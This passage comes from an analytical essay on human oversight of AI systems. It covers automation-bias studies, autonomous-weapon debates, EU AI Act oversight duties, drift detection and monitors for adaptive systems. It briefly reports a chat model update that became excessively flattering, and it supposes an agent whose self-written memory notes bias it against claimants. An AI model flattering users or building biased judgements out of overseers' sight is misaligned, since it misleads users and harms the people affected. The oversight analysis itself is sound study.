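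*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial of people with relevant expertise. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with at least 20 hours of training in using AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to wrong advice, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The doctors also had about twelve minutes per case, whereas someone reviewing targets may have only seconds.

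### Which remedies work

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether training or a second person reduced errors. Training that specifically covered automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. People who know about the bias seem to check bad advice more often, but it is harder to check for a warning that never appears. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. This weakens the case for rules that simply require a second approval, and it is consistent with the F/A-18 case, in which several groups made the same mistake.

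In another experiment the same year, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds. Holding reviewers to account may therefore help if they have time to check, but it cannot give three minutes to a reviewer who has only 80 seconds.

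Explanations have helped reviewers less than many designers hoped. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. An explanation can therefore make a bad recommendation more persuasive, particularly if the reviewer cannot check it independently.

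Delaying the advice has worked better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to request it, and others had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. A 30-second wait would also take more than a third of the 80 seconds each officer had per target, so an army that wanted this benefit would have to slow the proposals or add staff.

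None of these experiments used soldiers in combat, and most measured performance over an hour or two. An army would need to plant errors to learn how many its own reviewers catch, and civilian agencies should do the same.

### When there are only seconds

In September 2026, Singapore objected to Irish wording that, in its view, seemed to require constant human control. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability or capacity to intervene meaningfully.

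Singapore is probably right about single engagements. The supervisor in the example above needed 12 seconds to stop one attack, and an operator who has to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles may be killed before finishing. Finland raised a similar objection to the Irish wording. The United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene, but only "to the extent feasible".

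The reply is that people still control when, where and against what they switch the system on. Pakistan pointed out that human beings set a weapon's area, duration and target profile and keep the ability to deactivate it, since "there is no other actor who would do these things". Norway said the proposal did not require constant control. It read the text to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply the result of that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

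Norway also said that a judgement before activation is not always enough. The law of war requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway suggested limiting the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before someone authorises it again. Pakistan argued that a commander can act diligently and still be unable to restrain the weapon. Sri Lanka went further and called indirect control a legal loophole, because it would allow attacks without active real-time supervision.

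The draft allowed a weapon to change its mission substantially if a human authorised the change. Belgium feared that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify someone operating the system.

The Tornado case supports much of the reply. The crew had a minute to prevent the mistake, but others had longer. Before the war, planners could have narrowed the software's criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. They could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, or kept the battery from operating on its own until its communications equipment arrived. Once the fighting had begun and it became clear that there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the air, commanders could also have reconsidered the automatic settings.

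Control of this kind depends on someone reviewing the settings while the system is running. A ship's crew may reasonably let its guns fire automatically during a missile attack on the open sea, when there is too little time to approve each shot. That reason no longer applies if the crew leaves the guns in automatic mode after the attack, when airliners have returned to the area, because they had plenty of time to switch it off.

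## Turning civilian oversight laws into working duties

The European Union has made human oversight a binding legal duty, which the parties to the CCW have not managed to do for weapons. Its AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score people for credit or assess claims for welfare benefits. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. It lists what an overseer must be able to do but gives almost no numbers, so each organisation must work out how much training, time and authority its staff need.

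### Who designs oversight and who assigns it

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

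The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

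Requiring both competence and authority comes close to the rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that nobody should be responsible for something they cannot control. But oversight can still fail if either the provider or the office using the system does its part badly. The provider's software may show only a score, or the office may give one employee thousands of cases.

### Two people for a biometric match

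Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other physical features with a database to identify them. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately" verified it. The rule does not apply to ordinary identity checks, such as unlocking a phone with a face scan.

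Having the two checkers work separately can greatly reduce the number of false matches they miss. If each misses one in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees that the first has approved the match and trusts that judgement, the figure may remain close to one in ten. Even checkers working separately can make the same mistake, since a blurred photograph could mislead both.

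The Act lets EU or national lawmakers remove the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm, so the exception could make the rule much less useful.

### When the duties begin

Duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

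*Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that starts scoring claimants with such a system in November 2027 could therefore do so for more than two and a half years before article 14 applied.

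### When a human step is only nominal

Article 22 of the EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to such an agency. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends, so that the decision is not "solely" automated.

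The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit-scoring company involved. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend.

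The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid article 22. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment depends on how banks behaved: the German court had found that a low score led them to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court did not put a percentage on "almost all" or examine what the bank's employees did before they refused a loan.

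Guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require an employee's review to be more than a "token gesture." The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A review by an employee who sees only a score would fail this test, even if her job description lets her overrule it.

The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose a reviewer studies every file carefully and agrees with the score 98% of the time because the score is very accurate. Her work is more than a token gesture, but the outcome still follows the score in almost all cases. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the score may therefore count as the decision, so that the person affected can ask how it was calculated. This is less certain when one agency both scores and decides, because the court was partly concerned that, with two companies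 involved, the person might not be able to get that information from either.

### A welfare-fraud score

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 people. Each month its software gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and flags those above 80, about 400 claims. A case handler then decides whether to investigate, stop the payments or do nothing.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is classed as high-risk. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, includes a tool that flags benefit claims for a case handler to check for fraud. The tool is high-risk even though a handler checks its flags, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

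The Commission would exempt some narrower tools, such as one that only summarises medical reports for a handler who must also review the relevant information in those reports. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The Act also exempts software that detects financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring, but that exception does not extend to welfare.

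The following table turns each ability in article 14 into a duty that an inspector could check. The periods and training are invented examples, and another agency might reasonably choose others.

| Ability in article 14 | Who, with what training | Sees what | Within what time | May do what | Leaves what record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Case handler, after a two-day course and a test on known faults | List of known faults and weekly counts of flags by cause | Every Monday | Report a suspected fault | Test result and fault report |
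| Remain aware of automation bias | Case handler, after practice on files with planted wrong scores | The claim first, the score second | 45 minutes set aside per claim | Give her own view before seeing the score | Both views, with times |
| Interpret the output | Case handler, after a lesson on what scores mean | Reasons for the score, and how many similar flags proved correct | Before any decision | Ask the claimant for evidence | The evidence she used |
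| Disregard or override | Case handler, trained on benefit law | The whole file and the claimant's reply | Ten working days | Clear the flag without a superior's approval | Decision and reasons |
| Intervene or stop | Duty manager, after two drills a year | Alerts about sudden changes in the number of flags | One hour | Switch off scoring while payments continue | Time, reason and claims affected |

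For example, a cleaner paid every four weeks might receive wages on both 2 March and 30 March. The software wrongly treats the second payment as undeclared income and gives her a score of 86. The handler opens her claim, sees the two dates and recognises the error from the course. The handler then clears the flag, and payments on the claim continue without interruption.

The same handler could easily have failed if the agency had organised her work differently. If her screen had shown "86, high risk" and no pay dates, she would have had nothing to compare with the score. She might also have read 86 as an 86% chance of fraud, when perhaps only one in five claims with such scores is fraudulent. And if she had needed a manager's signature to clear the flag but not to confirm it, confirming would have been easier.

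Hiding the score for a few minutes only partly prevents this, because the handler knows that a claim in her queue has a high score. The agency could mix in some unflagged claims so that she can infer less from a claim being in her queue. Reviewing them would take more time, and 400 flagged claims at 45 minutes each already take 300 hours a month. If a handler can spend 100 hours a month on reviews, the agency needs three handlers for the flagged claims alone. Article 26 calls this staffing "the necessary support", and an inspector can check it by comparing the rota with the number of flags.

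The agency should also consider what happens when someone presses the stop button. A machine tool is usually safe once it stops moving, but a benefits system that halts may leave people without rent money. For a benefits system, a "safe state" should mean that payments continue and staff go back to ordinary checks. Some fraudulent payments will get through in the meantime, and the agency should decide beforehand how long it will accept that.

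Six months of logs may not be enough either, because the cleaner might first learn of the score a year later, when the agency demands its money back. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, so the agency should probably keep them for at least as long as it can reclaim a payment or a claimant can appeal.

Organisations often have much weaker evidence than this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document oversight under article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart can show who manages the handler, but it can't show whether she had 45 minutes or could clear a flag.

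### The words that stay open

An agency could fill in every cell of the table and still not be sure it had complied, because several words in the law have no fixed meaning yet.

Article 14 uses the word "effectively" without setting an acceptable error rate. If handlers clear 60 of every 100 wrongful flags, the other 40 claimants still face an investigation or lose money. A supplier could call this effective because handlers correct most of the errors, but those 40 claimants would probably disagree.

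"Appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list of abilities. A supplier might argue that welfare software does not need a stop button because the agency can ignore the scores. That argument would be poor if high scores automatically delayed payments, but fair if they only changed the order of a reading list.

Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and support, but what is necessary depends on the system. Half a day's training might be enough for a tool that checks addresses but far too little for the fraud score. The duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias is also easy to meet if a warning on the login screen is enough. In the experiments by Skitka and colleagues, even training specifically about this bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

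The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty. Organisations that use AI originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to support its development, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* quotes a new sentence under which they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains. An agency therefore can't rely on the general literacy rule when an inspector asks about the handler's competence.

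### A rule written in numbers

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, shows how much more exact an oversight rule can be. It covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver does not have to steer or watch the road constantly, but must be ready to take over.

*Driver monitoring.* The car must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise, it must warn the driver immediately and, within 15 seconds, ask them to take over.

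The takeover request must become more insistent within four seconds. It continues until the driver takes over or the car starts its fallback manoeuvre.

If the driver does not respond to the request, the car begins a fallback manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, and should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

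An engineer can use these values to calculate how early the car must ask the driver to take over. At 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking to a stop at that rate takes another 163 metres. If the car has identified roadworks ahead that it cannot handle, it must therefore issue a takeover request at least 524 metres before them. The regulation also requires the car to record events such as these requests, so investigators can check afterwards what it did.

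In a sudden emergency, the car must brake or swerve by itself because a person could not take over in time. The Uber test car in Tempe left such emergencies to its operator. Ten seconds may still be too short for a driver who has been absorbed in a film to take over, but anyone who thinks so can dispute a specific number.

UN rules on driving have since developed in two directions. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help steer and brake while the driver remains responsible, and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, for a vote that June. The draft relies less on fixed values. It calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and for monitoring once the cars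 are on the road. Fixed values seem to suit a car that stays in its lane on a motorway better than one that has to drive throughout a city.

### Why welfare and hiring have no ten-second rule

Numerical requirements work for lane keeping partly because almost everyone agrees on what has gone wrong when a car crashes, and the crash happens within seconds of the mistake. Engineers can measure reaction times and braking distances, which vary within a fairly narrow range. The car can also stop as a fallback, which is usually safer than carrying on.

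A wrongful fraud flag may take months to discover, if anyone discovers it at all. Some claimants do not appeal because they are afraid, ill or unable to understand the letter. Mistakes in hiring are even harder to find, because an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

People also disagree about which errors matter more. If the agency raises its threshold from 80 to 90, fewer honest claimants will come under suspicion, but more fraud will go unnoticed. Deciding how many honest people the agency may investigate to catch one who is cheating is a political choice, not an engineering one. A welfare system also has no neutral default, since both paying and withholding money can be wrong.

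This is a good reason not to copy the ten-second rule, but a law should still use some numbers. A regulator could set a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a deadline for answering a claimant without deciding how much fraud is tolerable. Such limits would expose an office that gave the handler two minutes per claim, though they would not prove that her decisions were right.

### Standards and guidance in late 2026

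EU technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. A company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. But the standards were still late in July 2026, and the amending law lists the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

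The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, in 2024. They have also been working on guidance on human oversight, numbered 42105. Following an international standard does not by itself give a company the legal presumption of compliance with the Act. A general standard also has to cover both border control and school admissions, so it will more likely require companies to set and justify their own limits than specify 45 minutes for the welfare handler.

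Official guidance is incomplete too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but they are not binding, and separate guidelines on providers' and deployers' duties are still to come. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is devoted to article 14 and refers to the Act's text of June 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum found, in its summary of the 2026 changes, that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervising the Act, so agencies in some countries might not know whom to ask.

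### Duties that people may be unable to perform

Critics object that the Act asks overseers to do something people are bad at. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the law for relying on oversight "when there is no evidence that it actually works". A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

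The legal scholar Ben Green gave the most developed version of this argument in 2022, after examining 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do the tasks these policies give them. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifting the blame to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

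Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos partly succeeded in reducing overreliance, so "no evidence" is too strong. Green's concern about blame is harder to dismiss. If the handler misses the two pay dates, she could be blamed for the engineer's failure to account for four-weekly wages, which would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The Act requires human oversight in addition to data quality, accuracy and risk management, and article 14 directs it particularly at risks that persist despite these measures. The Commission's position on classification likewise holds that adding a case handler does not excuse a provider from the other requirements. The Act also explicitly mentions automation bias. It places its duties on providers and deployers, so they, not the case handler, are legally responsible if she lacks enough time or a useful display to oversee the system.

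That is a good answer to who should be responsible, but a weaker one to whether oversight works. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to measure how many wrong scores the handlers catch. Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it as the policy assumes. A welfare agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving its handlers a few hundred old claims with known outcomes and some planted errors. If the handlers missed most of the errors even with 45 minutes per claim, the agency would have a strong reason not to switch the system on, regardless of its oversight plan.

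## Overseeing systems that change after approval

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after approval, either because people change it or because they let it change itself. For example, a welfare agency might test its claim handlers by planting errors in old claims and counting how many they catch. The result applies to one version of the agency's software and may no longer hold after the supplier retrains the model.

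### Four kinds of change

Some systems learn during use. A spam filter may adjust itself whenever someone marks a message as junk, so it has no fixed versions and may treat the same message differently in the morning and the afternoon.

Under periodic retraining, developers collect new cases and train a new version, perhaps once a month. They can test each version before releasing it, which is impossible when a system learns from each case as it arrives.

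Suppliers can update a system from outside the organisation that uses it, sometimes without warning. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An office that used the model for this task throughout would have received less accurate answers under the same product name.

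An AI agent is software that uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. It can change even if the underlying model stays the same, because it keeps notes on earlier tasks and its users connect it to new tools.

### Why an approval covers one version

A test measures how a specific version of the software handled a specific set of cases. If the software or the cases change, the result can only be used to predict how the system will perform, though the prediction may be good if the change is small. Lawyers who review a weapon before an army buys it face the same limit.

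An update that reduces a system's errors can still make the remaining ones harder for its overseers to catch. Suppose the old version of the welfare software gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong, and the new version gets 40 wrong, but 30 of those are claims that the old version handled correctly. The handler has learned to look for wages paid every four weeks, but the new errors concern something else.

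In an experiment reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had participants learn when to trust a simulated adviser. After an update that made the adviser more accurate overall but introduced unfamiliar errors, the participants and the adviser together could perform worse than before. A new version may therefore require new training for its overseers as well as new tests. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at a UN consultation on autonomous weapons in January 2026 wanted the text to require this because AI systems change continually.

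### When outputs become training data

A system can also influence the data it is later trained on. Suppose the welfare agency investigates only the claims its software flags. The agency then finds fraud only among those claims, so the next version is trained on fraud that the previous version could already detect.

Suppose one in five investigated claims turns out to be fraudulent in each of two districts. If the software sends handlers 60 cases from the northern district and 40 from the southern one, they will find 12 frauds in the north and 8 in the south. If developers retrain it on these counts without allowing for the number of investigations, the north will appear to have 50% more fraud than the south, and the software may send even more northern cases. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically how such a process can concentrate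 patrols in one neighbourhood whatever the true crime rates. They proposed giving less weight to crimes found in places that police visit often.

The agency could also investigate a random sample of claims, including unflagged ones. This takes staff time and subjects some honest people to checks, but the resulting evidence does not depend on which claims the software flags.

Human oversight can reinforce a system's errors. If a tired handler confirms a wrong flag, developers may record her decision as the correct answer and train the next version on it. The software's outputs will then match its overseers' decisions more often, and a manager who measures only agreement will see an improvement. To prevent this, someone who has not seen the software's score has to judge at least part of the training data.

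### Freezing a system in use

The simplest way to keep an approval valid is to stop the system from learning while people rely on it. Developers freeze the model's numerical settings and record a version number. They can still train a separate copy on new cases and release it after testing. This replaces continuous learning with periodic retraining and lets people reject a change before it is released.

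A model can become unreliable without being modified, because the conditions under which it was approved can change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did so because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the program, though still the approved version, was raising spurious alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes the case.

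Freezing a system also has to cover everything that affects its behaviour. An agency that fixes an agent's model but lets the agent keep writing notes has frozen only part of the system.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application to describe future changes. Without such a plan, significant modifications after authorisation generally require a new submission, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

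A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

- the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The method controls later versions more than any other part of the plan. It should specify what data the manufacturer will use, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests a new version must pass and how users will receive that version. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If it passes and the plan describes the change, the manufacturer documents the result and needs no new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a modification still requires a submission.

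An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It rates the picture, shows the user how to move the probe and automatically saves good clips. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and specialists judged almost 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

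The FDA's decision summary describes a protocol for later changes to the device's algorithms. The manufacturer may change them if the new version meets fixed acceptance criteria, tested with measures and statistical methods the FDA has already reviewed. The protocol is meant to keep these changes from harming the clinical performance that the device's intended use depends on. A version that diagnosed heart disease by itself would have a different intended use, so the protocol would not cover it.

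Under this arrangement, reviewers decide what would count as an acceptable future version before anyone has built it, and they have time to think. But they can set criteria only for problems they foresee. A retrained model might pass every agreed test and still perform worse on a group of patients that nobody thought to test separately.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach but with a different reviewer. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the modified system stays with the same user.

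Under article 3(23), a change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Under article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk.

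Systems that continue to learn don't need another assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed at the start. The welfare supplier could plan to retrain its fraud score every month on new claims, within stated limits on wrongful flags. If it then used the software to set payment amounts, that would change the software's purpose and require another assessment. Replacing the model with one from another company is harder to classify because it depends on whether compliance suffers, and the supplier may have to do much of the assessment to find out.

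artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition vague and says that this leaves organisations uncertain, especially when they build on general-purpose models meant for adaptation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) takes up several difficult cases, including hiring software and a general-purpose system that gains the capabilities of an agent.

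For most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including welfare and hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It therefore writes the plan for future changes and decides whether that plan is good enough, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device. A provider could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost no change would count as unforeseen. An inspector could object later, but the system might have changed many times by then.

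Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The random sample of claims would be one such measure. The article does not specify how large the sample should be.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can sometimes let a system change freely and still guarantee part of its behaviour. Lui Sha described a method for this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, but a simple one, whose behaviour engineers can verify thoroughly, can take over. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose newer flight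 controls have a backup based on those of the older 747.

Take the automated delivery vehicle, now with a route planner that learns. The simple controller can do only one thing, which is to brake in a straight line. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the braking rate. At 5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 6 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over before the clear distance ahead falls to 6 metres. Waiting until the vehicle has already left the safe range would be too late.

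If the planner learns to drive at 7 metres per second, the required distance rises to 11.2 metres, and the monitor switches earlier. Nobody has to understand why the planner now drives faster. However, the guarantee holds only if the planner cannot alter the monitor, the simple controller or the braking values.

The guarantee also depends on what the monitor can detect. If the vehicle's sensor software ignores everything under forty centimetres, the monitor will register the road as clear even if a toddler is sitting in it. A separate sensor for the simple controller would help. The brakes may wear, so someone has to check that 2.5 is still the right value.

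The method works best when engineers can state the danger in physical terms and a safe action exists. A weapon could have a similar monitor that ends its mission at the edge of an authorised area, whatever its targeting software has learned. The monitor would not stop the weapon from attacking a tractor inside that area. Welfare software has no equivalent of braking, but the agency can cap the number of claims its software flags each week. This limits the damage from a bad update, though any particular flag could still be wrong.

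### Staged release and rollback

Developers can also limit the damage by releasing a new version gradually. They may first run it alongside the old one without acting on its output. Then they use it for a small share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, and expand its use only if people find no serious problem. If people do find one, the developers return to the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

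OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows how human judgement can be disregarded in this process. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model excessively flattering, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, and the testers had no power to stop it. A staged release needs someone with the authority to stop it because of a doubt that the measurements do not yet support.

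Rolling back an update does not undo the effects it has already had. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and people had to repair many of them by hand. If the welfare agency returns to last month's version, it still has to find the claimants whose payments stopped in the meantime, which it can do only if it logged which version scored each claim.

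### How long it takes to notice drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or error rate. Suppose a regulator approved a system on the assumption that 5% of its decisions are wrong, and the true rate rises to 8%. To detect the rise, people need labelled cases, meaning cases where someone has established the right answer.

A few extra errors could be bad luck, so the overseers need a test. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the error rate is still 5%, and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. They look only for a rise, which makes the test one-sided. The usual approximation for the number of labelled cases is

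n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the assumed rate, 0.05, and p₁ is the higher rate, 0.08. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and chance of detection. The top of the fraction is about 0.587 and the bottom is 0.03, so n is about 383. In 383 cases, the overseers would expect about 19 errors at the assumed rate and about 31 at the higher rate, and they would raise the alarm at 27 errors.

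If staff can label 50 cases a week, they need 7.7 weeks to label enough for a verdict. A system that changes every week will have changed seven times by then, so the overseers' verdict will cover a mix of versions, most of which are no longer in use.

They could instead judge each weekly version on its own 50 cases. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, they would have to raise an alarm only after six or more errors, and a version with an 8% error rate has only about a 21% chance of producing that many. They would also raise about two false alarms a year on a system that had not got worse.

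Pooling the weeks makes it harder to detect an increase in errors that begins partway through. If the error rate was 5% for the first half of the 383 cases and 8% for the second half, the average is 6.5%, and the chance of an alarm falls from 80% to about 40%. Reviewers also could not tell from an alarm which update caused the increase.

Slower updates and more labels both help. The table shows how long it takes to collect 383 cases and how much time a version used for 13 weeks would then have left.

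| Labelled cases a week | Time to collect 383 | Time left for a version used for 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
| 100 | 3.8 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| 383 | 1 week | 12 weeks |

With 50 labels a week, updating every eight weeks would barely leave time to act, because the verdict on each version would come only two or three days before the next version replaced it. Updating every 13 weeks would give people more than a month to act on the verdict. To keep weekly updates, the agency would need 383 labels a week, and each verdict would still come just as the version went out of use. If each label takes 45 minutes, like the handler's reviews, 383 labels would take about 287 hours a week, compared with 37.5 hours for 50 labels.

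Large changes are much easier to detect. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 150 cases, or three weeks at 50 a week, and a rise to 15% takes about 44, or less than a week. An agency with few staff can therefore expect to catch a disastrous update quickly, but it will be slow to catch a moderately bad one, which can still do a good deal of harm. If the system makes 2,000 decisions a week, three extra errors per hundred add up to about 460 over 7.7 weeks.

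These figures apply if staff choose cases at random and learn the right answer immediately. If they learn it only after an appeal three months later, the 7.7 weeks become about five months.

Testers can shorten the wait by running every new version on the same large set of old labelled cases before release. This needs no new labels and can reveal damage done by the update itself. It would not have revealed the change in Michigan's patients, because the old cases came from before the pandemic. The set also loses value if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes.

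### Agents that accumulate memory

It may be unclear when a new version of an agent begins. Suppose the welfare agency uses an agent to help prepare files. After two cases of fraud, the agent writes itself a note that people who send payslips late are usually hiding income. It consults the note in later cases and describes those claimants less favourably. Nobody has retrained the agent, and its version number is the same.

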